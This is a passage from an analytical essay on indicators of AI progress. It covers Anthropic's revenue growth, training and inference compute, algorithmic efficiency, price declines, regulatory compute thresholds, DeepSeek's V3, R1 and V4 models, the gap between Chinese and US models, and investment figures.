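However, growth has already slowed. *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was 1,127 percent higher than a year earlier, a 12-fold increase. But *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports growth of 45 percent over the previous quarter, which compounds to only 4.4-fold a year. Most of the 12-fold increase must therefore have come before the summer. The table starts from $81 billion and shows how much the choice of growth rate matters.

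| Yearly growth | Basis | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3-fold | Third quarter of 2026 against a year earlier | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 4.9-fold | October 2026 alone | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 4.4-fold | Third quarter of 2026 against the second | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 2-fold | Illustration of a sharper slowdown | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

Growth at nearly all startups slows as they get bigger, which is the usual objection to the forecast. Zoom and Moderna grew explosively during the pandemic and then stopped. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its growth may slow sharply. Defenders reply that most startups find one successful product and run out of customers for it, while AI companies keep replacing their product with a more capable one. On that view, if revenue kept more than doubling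 each year well beyond $100 billion, that would be a sign that AI was becoming much more useful.

Computing capacity is a tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, so tenfold revenue growth would require sales per dollar of compute to rise 2.5-fold every year. The company could manage that only for a short time, by raising prices or moving chips from research to customers. Its recent revenue growth, between four- and fivefold, is close to the growth of its compute spending. EconoTimes puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. The company is betting heavily on further growth, but the half due by 2030 averages only a little over $100 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with $10 trillion of revenue in 2028.

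Critics also call the argument circular. If only AGI could earn $10 trillion a year, then anyone who assumes revenue will reach $10 trillion has already assumed AGI. Past revenue growth is still evidence of how quickly AI is becoming more useful, and can support a forecast for the next year or so. A longer forecast needs a separate reason to think AI will keep improving fast enough, which would have to come from compute or capability scores.

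High revenue does not prove that a company has AGI. Walmart, for example, sells around $700 billion of goods a year. Defenders of revenue as an indicator answer that Walmart mainly captures spending that would otherwise go to other shops, while an AI company with $10 trillion of revenue, nearly a tenth of world production, would have to be doing useful work in almost every industry. This argument seems right if the company reaches that revenue within two or three years. Over a decade, though, models only slightly better than today's might earn that much just by being more widely used.

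### How companies count revenue

Comparing AI developers' revenue requires care because they can count sales through partners in two ways. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a developer's model and the provider keeps $20. The developer can report either $100 or $80 of revenue. If it reports $100, it will look 25 percent larger than a rival that reports $80 for the same sales.

A consistent difference of this size hardly affects a forecast. At tenfold annual growth, it moves the forecast date by about five weeks. Changing the method partway through a series distorts the forecast more, because a switch from $80 to $100 would look like 25 percent growth.

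Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from taking business from its competitors, so the combined revenue of all the leading developers, counted in the same way, would be a better series to extrapolate. That total would still depend on prices. If competition halved the price of AI and customers used twice as much, revenue would stay the same while AI did twice the work. Revenue can also be gamed, because a company can increase it by selling below cost. This does not seem to explain much of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as profitable on an adjusted basis, and its operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue.

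Falling prices also make the revenue growth more impressive. Nordhaus's condition for information to take over an economy is that people increase their use of it faster than its price falls. The price of a given level of AI capability has been dropping steeply, yet Anthropic's revenue has multiplied. AI is meeting this condition within its own market, although that market is still only about a thousandth of the world economy.

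## Does training compute still predict capability?

Forecasting from compute relies on capability rising predictably with training compute. This relationship held well for language models until about 2024. Since then, some of the best models have used less training compute than weaker ones, and developers have mostly stopped publishing the figures that would show how often this happens.

Even before 2024, training compute was only one part of effective compute. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and the efficiency of pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. In orders of magnitude, compute adds 0.70 a year and efficiency adds 0.48, so compute accounts for about 59 percent of the growth. That share depends on the efficiency estimate, and estimates, including those from Cunningham and colleagues, vary widely.

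| What the efficiency estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 80% |
| Pre-training, larger models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 10.5-fold | 68% |
| Pre-training, the usual estimate | 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| All stages of building a model | 3.5-fold | 17.5-fold | 56% |
| All stages, highest estimate | 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |

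Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a central figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He also adopts an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in METR's time horizon, which leaves 54 percent for compute. That is close to 59 percent, though both figures depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute developers used.

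### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The 3-fold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared 230 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of error halved about every eight months, and that models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind that number. They took a small modern language model, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Adding other researchers' estimates for better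 data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs that use only part of the network at a time brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found much of the missing factor by varying the size of the models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, they estimate that switching to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold came from Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that developers should increase data as fast as model size, and this gain also grows with scale. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that on a log scale.

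The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the estimated rate at which LSTMs improve with compute would change the 352-fold figure considerably. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything else that developers introduced after 2023. Still, the finding explains why small-scale tests and historical comparisons produce such different results, and reinforcement learning might also depend on scale.

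The rate of algorithmic progress also has no single correct value, because it depends on the baseline model. If a developer trains ever larger models of one modern design, their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM. It stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so relative to the transformer, the growth rate is zero.

This result mostly supports the compute view. If 88 percent of efficiency growth appears only because developers keep scaling up, and a forecaster credits all of that to compute, compute's share of the growth rises from 59 to 95 percent. That is an upper bound, because the gains also depended on inventions such as the transformer. But a forecaster who treats compute and efficiency as independent trends will probably underestimate how much a slowdown in compute would slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers might not discover some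 improvements without large experiments, because the gains look modest in small ones.

### What falling prices add

Prices are another check on efficiency, because sellers publish them even when they keep training compute secret. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

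The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. This may be partly why Epoch AI's earlier estimates varied so widely. Roodman and Bye suggest that sellers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Only part of the 13-fold fall in price comes from more efficient algorithms. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5, and shrinking profit margins explain some of the remaining factor of nearly 9. *The Price of Progress* tries to remove both effects by looking at open-weight models, which many companies can compete to sell, and then adjusting for hardware gains. By Tadepalli's account, this gives an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. That figure measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train one, but it is close to the usual estimate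 for pre-training.

The price buyers pay for finished work has fallen by far less than 13-fold. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half in a year. This fall is smaller presumably in part because Zhu's index covers the whole market, not just the cheapest model at each level. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

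### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after training it with roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Its scores don't really show that scaling had stopped working, though many people saw the model as proof of that. By OpenAI's figures, it answered 71 percent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, compared with 54 percent for the older GPT-4o. Denain's comparison of models associated a tenfold increase in compute with a gain of about 12 points, so GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend. But OpenAI's own small reasoning model had reached 75 percent a few weeks earlier. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI also considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

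After pre-training, developers make a reasoning model by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards chains of reasoning leading to correct answers. At first this stage added very little to total training compute. The long reasoning that the finished model writes before each answer adds nothing to that total, because it happens after training.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later stages of training. The new methods let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute in the final training run. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep the later stages at $2 million, and get the same result. The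 factor of ten is rough and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, and another such step would have taken around 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on coding, search and many other useful tasks. Anyone who had predicted GPT-5's abilities from its training compute alone would have expected it to be less capable than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also found dramatic benchmark gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5, as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

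Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experimentation and specially designed training problems, both of which are harder to manage with a larger model, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If the largest training runs grew 5-fold a year, they would have grown 56-fold over the same period. Both figures can be right because the largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, ranked high in training compute but did not clearly beat its competitors on benchmarks.

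The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the same break. Its highest score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, while Epoch AI puts the trend for non-reasoning models at only 6 points a year. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so 5-fold annual growth should add around 10 points a year before any gain in efficiency. A forecast based on compute alone would therefore have overestimated progress in non-reasoning models and underestimated it in reasoning models.

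Epoch AI expected the old relationship between training compute and capability to return. Compute for reinforcement learning was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months. After that, developers could scale it further only by increasing total training compute, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 models set new capability records in 2026, but it is unclear whether they used more training compute, because Cunningham and colleagues describe compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain.

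Training compute therefore still seems useful for comparing models built by similar methods, or for explaining progress over five or ten years. It has become a poor guide to which of this year's models is best, and it did not predict the most important change in how developers build models.

### Counting the rest of the compute

A developer can divide its chips among pre-training, reinforcement learning, generating training data, running experiments and serving customers, and it moves them to wherever they seem most useful. Compute used in the largest training run covers only one of these uses. Total compute is less affected by how the developer divides its chips, which is the main reason to expect it to predict capability better.

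In 2025, OpenAI's models became more capable even though its final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. Its total research compute was growing, with projected spending rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Allowing for better chips, that would be roughly 2.7 times as much computation.

Most of that total goes to experiments. OpenAI's 90 percent share in 2024 doesn't seem unusual, since Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. Researchers find better algorithms through experiments, so experimental compute should help predict efficiency gains before they appear in a final training run.

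More inference compute per question improves a reasoning model's answers, and more inference compute overall lets people run more copies of a model for longer. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November 2026, Li estimates that the world's AI chips could do 4.6 times as much agentic work as a year earlier, meaning work in which a model carries out many steps by itself. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. Capacity grew faster because newer systems are also better at moving data in and out of memory, which takes up much of the time when a model writes one token at a time. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be rising much faster than the capacity to supply them.

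Training compute should predict what a model can do, and inference capacity should predict how much of that work it can do and for how many people. Forecasters interested in economic effects or automated research may care more about inference capacity. Tadepalli, for instance, builds his model of AI research around inference compute because it determines how many automated researchers a laboratory can run.

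The argument for broader measures is still mostly theoretical. Nobody has a long enough record of experimental or total compute at the leading laboratories to show that either tracks capability better than the largest training run does. Total compute also combines research with running models for customers, so a company could double its total by selling more of an old model.

### From published figures to estimates

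Developers have rarely published training compute since 2024, so most points on recent charts are estimates. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three misplaces a model by about eight months on a trend of 5-fold annual growth. That error hardly matters over a decade, but it is larger than the gap between some competing frontier models.

Errors in the growth rate of training compute also distort estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and training compute grows 4-fold instead of 5-fold, efficiency must be growing 3.75-fold instead of 3-fold. Errors in capability scores have a similar effect, so a benchmark can be good enough to rank models but too unreliable to measure how fast they are improving. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price decline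 moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

Even a cooperative developer would have trouble giving a single figure for training compute. Epoch AI raises, but does not settle, the question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training data for it. Including that compute could make the small model's total look very large, while excluding it hides the small model's dependence on the larger one.

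Company-wide spending is becoming easier to estimate than spending on individual training runs, because some AI companies now have to file accounts with regulators. Researchers have used such filings to estimate how much several laboratories spend on research compute. Cunningham and colleagues still want figures for individual models trained after 2024, because nobody can measure recent efficiency gains properly without them.

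### Compute thresholds in law

Governments use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act counts compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it combines an input indicator with an impact indicator.

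Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform much larger predecessors, and methods that improve a model after training, such as using more compute at inference, may not count toward the threshold. She preferred thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

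Later events have supported much of this. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Reasoning methods could make a model with a tenth of GPT-4.5's training compute just as capable. Such a model would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in training, which is above the European threshold but well below California's.

In a 2024 paper on training compute in AI regulation, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They argued that regulators can calculate compute before a model exists, outsiders can partly verify it, and a high threshold exempts nearly all small developers. They proposed to base developers' obligations on capability tests and other evidence. The AI Act partly follows this approach. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite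 passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

Hooker's criticism is strongest against using a compute threshold alone to decide which models to regulate, which Heim and Koessler don't defend. A first filter can tolerate some errors, provided that someone checks for dangerous models below the threshold. It is harder to decide where to set the threshold as technology changes. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability would have to fall 3-fold a year to match efficiency gains, while one meant to catch only the largest models would have to rise 5-fold a year to match the growth of the largest training runs. If a regulator leaves the threshold unchanged, it will gradually cover more models but also miss more small models that can do what only large ones could do before.

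## What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 showed about input indicators

The best-known challenge to training compute as an indicator came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In late December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a language model that scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported that training it cost under $6 million. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. By the end of the month, NBC DFW reported, DeepSeek's app had risen to the top of Apple's App Store and shaken US markets. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent, apparently because investors concluded that good models would need far fewer chips than expected.

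The cost figure had been public for a month by then. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim circulating at the time that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn attention when it came out. He suspected that R1 became famous partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning.

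### What DeepSeek reported

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. All stages of training together took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

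The largest saving probably came from the mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of V3 contain many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Training compute depends on how many parameters process each token, so a model that used all 671 billion for every token would have needed 18 times as much.

Other choices hardly changed the number of operations but let each chip perform them faster. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data. DeepSeek also compressed the cache in which a model stores information about earlier text, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

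The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use, gives V3's training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about an eleventh of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Chip-hours give a similar ratio. Meta ran 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or nearly 28 million chip-hours, which is ten times V3's total.

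DeepSeek's figures are also consistent with one another. To do that many operations in the reported time, the chips had to run at about a third of their top 16-bit speed, somewhat below what Meta achieved. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. This is not proof, because outsiders can check the size of a published model but not how many tokens its developer used, as Amodei pointed out, but the reported cost can be explained without a secret breakthrough.

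R1's reported cost was much lower than V3's. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price of $2 per chip-hour. About 101,000 of those hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Another 41,000 went to R1 itself and 5,000 to creating training data. The total leaves out V3, which R1 needed as its starting point, and earlier experiments with a smaller model.

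Those hours add only 5 percent to V3's total, so someone tracking training compute would have seen almost no change between V3 and R1. Yet R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, compared with 39.2 percent for V3 and 79.2 percent for o1. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for V3 and 75.7 percent for o1.

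### Ahead of the trend or on it?

Algorithmic efficiency was already improving about 3-fold a year, so V3 should have been cheaper to train than older models of similar ability. Whether it was even cheaper than expected from this trend depends on the older model used for comparison. The table shows the months between each model's release and V3's for the first two models, and the months between training periods for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

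| Comparison model | Training resources relative to V3 | Months earlier than V3 | Saving expected at 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 times the FLOP | 5 | 1.6-fold |
| GPT-4 | 6 times the FLOP | 21 | 6.8-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 4 to 7 times the dollars | 7 to 10 | 1.9-fold to 2.5-fold |

Llama is a poor baseline for V3 because Meta chose a conventional design that uses every parameter for every token. Compared with Llama, V3 looks like a jump of about two years. People often made this comparison partly because Meta had published Llama's details, while most of its competitors had not published theirs. Compared with GPT-4, V3's saving is almost exactly what the trend predicts, but V3 was also the better model, which puts it somewhat ahead of the trend.

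The Claude comparison rests on Amodei's statement that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, entered in the table as $20 million to $40 million. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about 4-fold a year, and judged V3 to be worse than the best US models by a factor of about two in compute. A model that much weaker and trained a year later could therefore cost an eighth as much and still be "on trend". The two training runs were 7 to 10 months apart, and over that period his assumptions give a saving of 4.5-fold to 6.3-fold, close to the actual saving.

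Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, the factor of two is his own judgment, and he did not give an exact cost for Sonnet. Still, even on a generous reading of the evidence, V3 was only a few times cheaper than expected, far short of fifty times. V3 was well ahead of other models with published weights and probably close to the trend among the best closed ones.

### Three mistakes about inputs

Even if V3 was more or less on trend, it came as a shock, partly because some people confused the cost of one training run with DeepSeek's total spending. Many also underestimated how many chips the company had, and many assumed that a given level of capability always takes the same amount of compute.

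DeepSeek's V3 report says that its $5.576 million figure for the training run excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Bank of America still called the figure "misleading" for leaving these out, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The figure also excludes salaries, and it uses a rental price for the hardware rather than what DeepSeek paid.

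The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s. Amodei estimated that they cost around $1 billion and that the leading US companies had only two or three times as many. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, V3's training run used about 4 percent of DeepSeek's chips for under two months. Renting all 50,000 for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, or 157 times the headline figure of $5.6 million. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the count, but even if DeepSeek had only a small fraction of that many chips, $5.6 million would be a bad measure of what it put into AI.

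People underestimated DeepSeek's chips partly because the United States had restricted sales to China since 2022. But the original rules allowed sales of the H800 until the government banned them in October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought its chips legally before then. Amodei argued that the controls could not keep tens of thousands of chips out of China but might keep out millions, since a company can hide $1 billion of purchases much more easily than $100 billion. Lennart Heim, who had defended compute thresholds as a first filter, argued that the controls had not had time to take full effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

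The assumption of a fixed ratio misled both optimists and pessimists about China. If efficiency triples each year, the gains make up for an 11-fold shortage of compute in a little over two years. Limiting a rival's chips can therefore delay a particular capability, but that alone can't prevent it for long. A cheap model is also not evidence that extra compute has stopped helping, because a developer with 11 times the chips can use the same methods to train a better one. Amodei expected companies to respond to lower costs by spending more, and he found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

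### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek took 16 months to release a successor to V3 with a new architecture. It released a preview of V4-Pro in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same formula as before, that is about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, not counting any later training. This is only three times V3's compute. At 5-fold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would have increased more than 8-fold over the same period.

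Both chips and money seem to have held DeepSeek back. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* cites Chinese reporting that the company had a serious training failure in mid-2025, that moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's delayed V4, and that it postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash. In April 2026 it began seeking outside investment. When it launched V4-Pro, DeepSeek warned that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests it could serve.

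Investors reacted much more calmly than they had to R1. Fortune (2026) reported the biggest effects among Chinese companies, with the chipmaker SMIC up 10 percent and two of DeepSeek's competitors down more than 9 percent.

DeepSeek's inputs have also become harder to observe. The company disclosed which chips it used to train V3 and how many chip-hours the training took, but its V4 report does not say which chips it used. Quartz (2026) reported that nobody outside the company knew how much of the work ran on Huawei hardware, while ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek still trained the model on Nvidia chips. US officials have asserted that these included smuggled Blackwells, a newer generation of Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China.

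US companies also accuse DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If this is true, some of the work behind V4 took place on American chips at American companies' expense, and no count of DeepSeek's own hardware would include it.

In September 2026, DeepSeek released a smaller model, V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that it uses up to 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies at most 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That is less than half of V4-Pro's compute, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the two models had comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding ability before their final stages of training. The compute needed for similar ability fell more than twofold in the five months between releases, compared with the usual 1.6-fold, though delays to V4 may have made the interval look shorter than it was.

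After further training, V4.1-Flash did better than V4-Pro in outside tests as well. DeepSeek (2026) decided to phase out the larger model and send its users to the smaller one until a new V4.1-Pro was ready. The smaller model also needed less computation for every answer, which helped a company short of chips. By early November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that V4.1-Pro had entered limited testing. On one developer's private set of 50 tasks, the number solved rose from 24 to 32, which is encouraging but a small sample.

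### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between Chinese and US models is a broader test of compute as an indicator, because US companies have far more of it. Epoch AI measures this gap with its capabilities index, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured it by testing V4-Pro on 9 benchmarks. Caixin Global (2026) reports a direct comparison of scores from Stanford HAI's annual index, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on the LiveBench benchmark.

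| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and US models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4-Pro and the best models, on reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | V4-Pro and the best US models | 8 months |
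| Stanford HAI, April 2026 | Best Chinese and US models | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best Chinese and US models on LiveBench | 3 percent |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement about V4-Pro. CAISI found that V4-Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its report. CAISI fixed its own list before seeing any results and included tests that developers could not have trained on. V4-Pro came within 3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics contests, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private software test and 46 to 79 on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but its method is more convincing than a developer's choice of benchmarks.

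Percentages are harder still to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the LiveBench gap at 15 percent early in 2026 and about 9 percent in May, while Stanford HAI had already reported 2.7 percent in April. The October figure comes from scores of 81.1 for V4.1-Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Two models with similar high scores can differ much more on harder tasks. DeepSeek itself reports that V4.1-Flash matches closed models on most benchmarks but falls short on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that early outside tests suggested the model was good value for money but not clearly ahead in capability.

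Even a gap in months depends on how it is measured. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, Epoch AI's 8 index points would be worth about seven months, not four. Either the best models improved unusually fast in early 2026 or the time between releases distorted the count. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly, so an analyst has to compare it with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all.

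A gap of seven months is compatible with compute mattering as much as forecasters say, because effective compute grows so fast. At 15-fold growth a year, a developer with five times as much effective compute as its rival is only seven months ahead, and one with ten times as much is about ten months ahead. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap without more chips by using methods that others have published. However, the gap cannot be used to measure how much compute matters, because nobody knows the training compute of the latest US models.

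### Which explanations have held up

The idea that compute no longer matters has proved the least accurate. Spending on data centers kept rising, and DeepSeek used more compute for V4-Pro but still could not serve everyone who wanted the model. Those who said the headline figure left out most of the cost were right, and DeepSeek had said so in its own report from the start.

Amodei's claim that V3 was on trend has also mostly held up. Chris McGuire, who favors strict export controls, accepts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with US ones in algorithmic efficiency. A related prediction has not come true so far. Amodei thought that many companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 only because reinforcement learning was still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease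 to be true" as everyone scaled it up. But in April 2026, two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Zhipu, had models about as good as DeepSeek's V4-Pro on most public benchmarks.

The evidence on export controls is mixed. McGuire credits them with helping to create the seven-month US lead. ChinaTalk expected the lead to grow because it calculated that Huawei's planned 2026 shipments of its newest chip equaled about a week of American production. DeepSeek's modest training runs and limited service are consistent with a chip shortage. But the average gap has been about seven months since 2023, and the estimates for 2026 show no clear widening. So far, the shortage is easier to see in how much compute DeepSeek can use and how many customers it can serve than in how far its models trail US models.

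## Do investment, talent and data signal progress in advance?

DeepSeek trailed much richer companies by only months, so progress must depend on more than chips. People also track money, researchers and data as inputs. These help a forecaster who already follows compute only if they change before capability does and add information that compute figures lack.

### Two meanings of investment

Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130 percent in a year. The data company Quid compiles this total from acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding rounds and share offerings. About $214 billion of it went to mergers and acquisitions, where the money mostly goes to a company's previous owners and does not directly fund new research. The total leaves out what companies spend on their own AI work. DeepSeek, for example, hardly appeared in such counts for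 years because a Chinese hedge fund funded it.

Capital spending measures what companies buy, mainly servers and data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta from their accounts. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Adding these totals to investment in AI companies would count some money twice. For example, if an investor buys shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI's rent pays for a new Microsoft data center, the same money appears in both totals.

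Capital spending mostly shows the same trend as chip supply, but in dollars. Combining its 84 percent growth with the 49 percent yearly gain in chips' performance per dollar gives 2.7-fold growth in computing power. That is close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, even though capital spending also includes buildings and Amazon's warehouses.

Budgets give earlier notice. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capital spending for 2026. But budgets can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, while its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Budgets may also leave out some spending. Meta owns only 20 percent of two data-center projects with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once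 they are ready.

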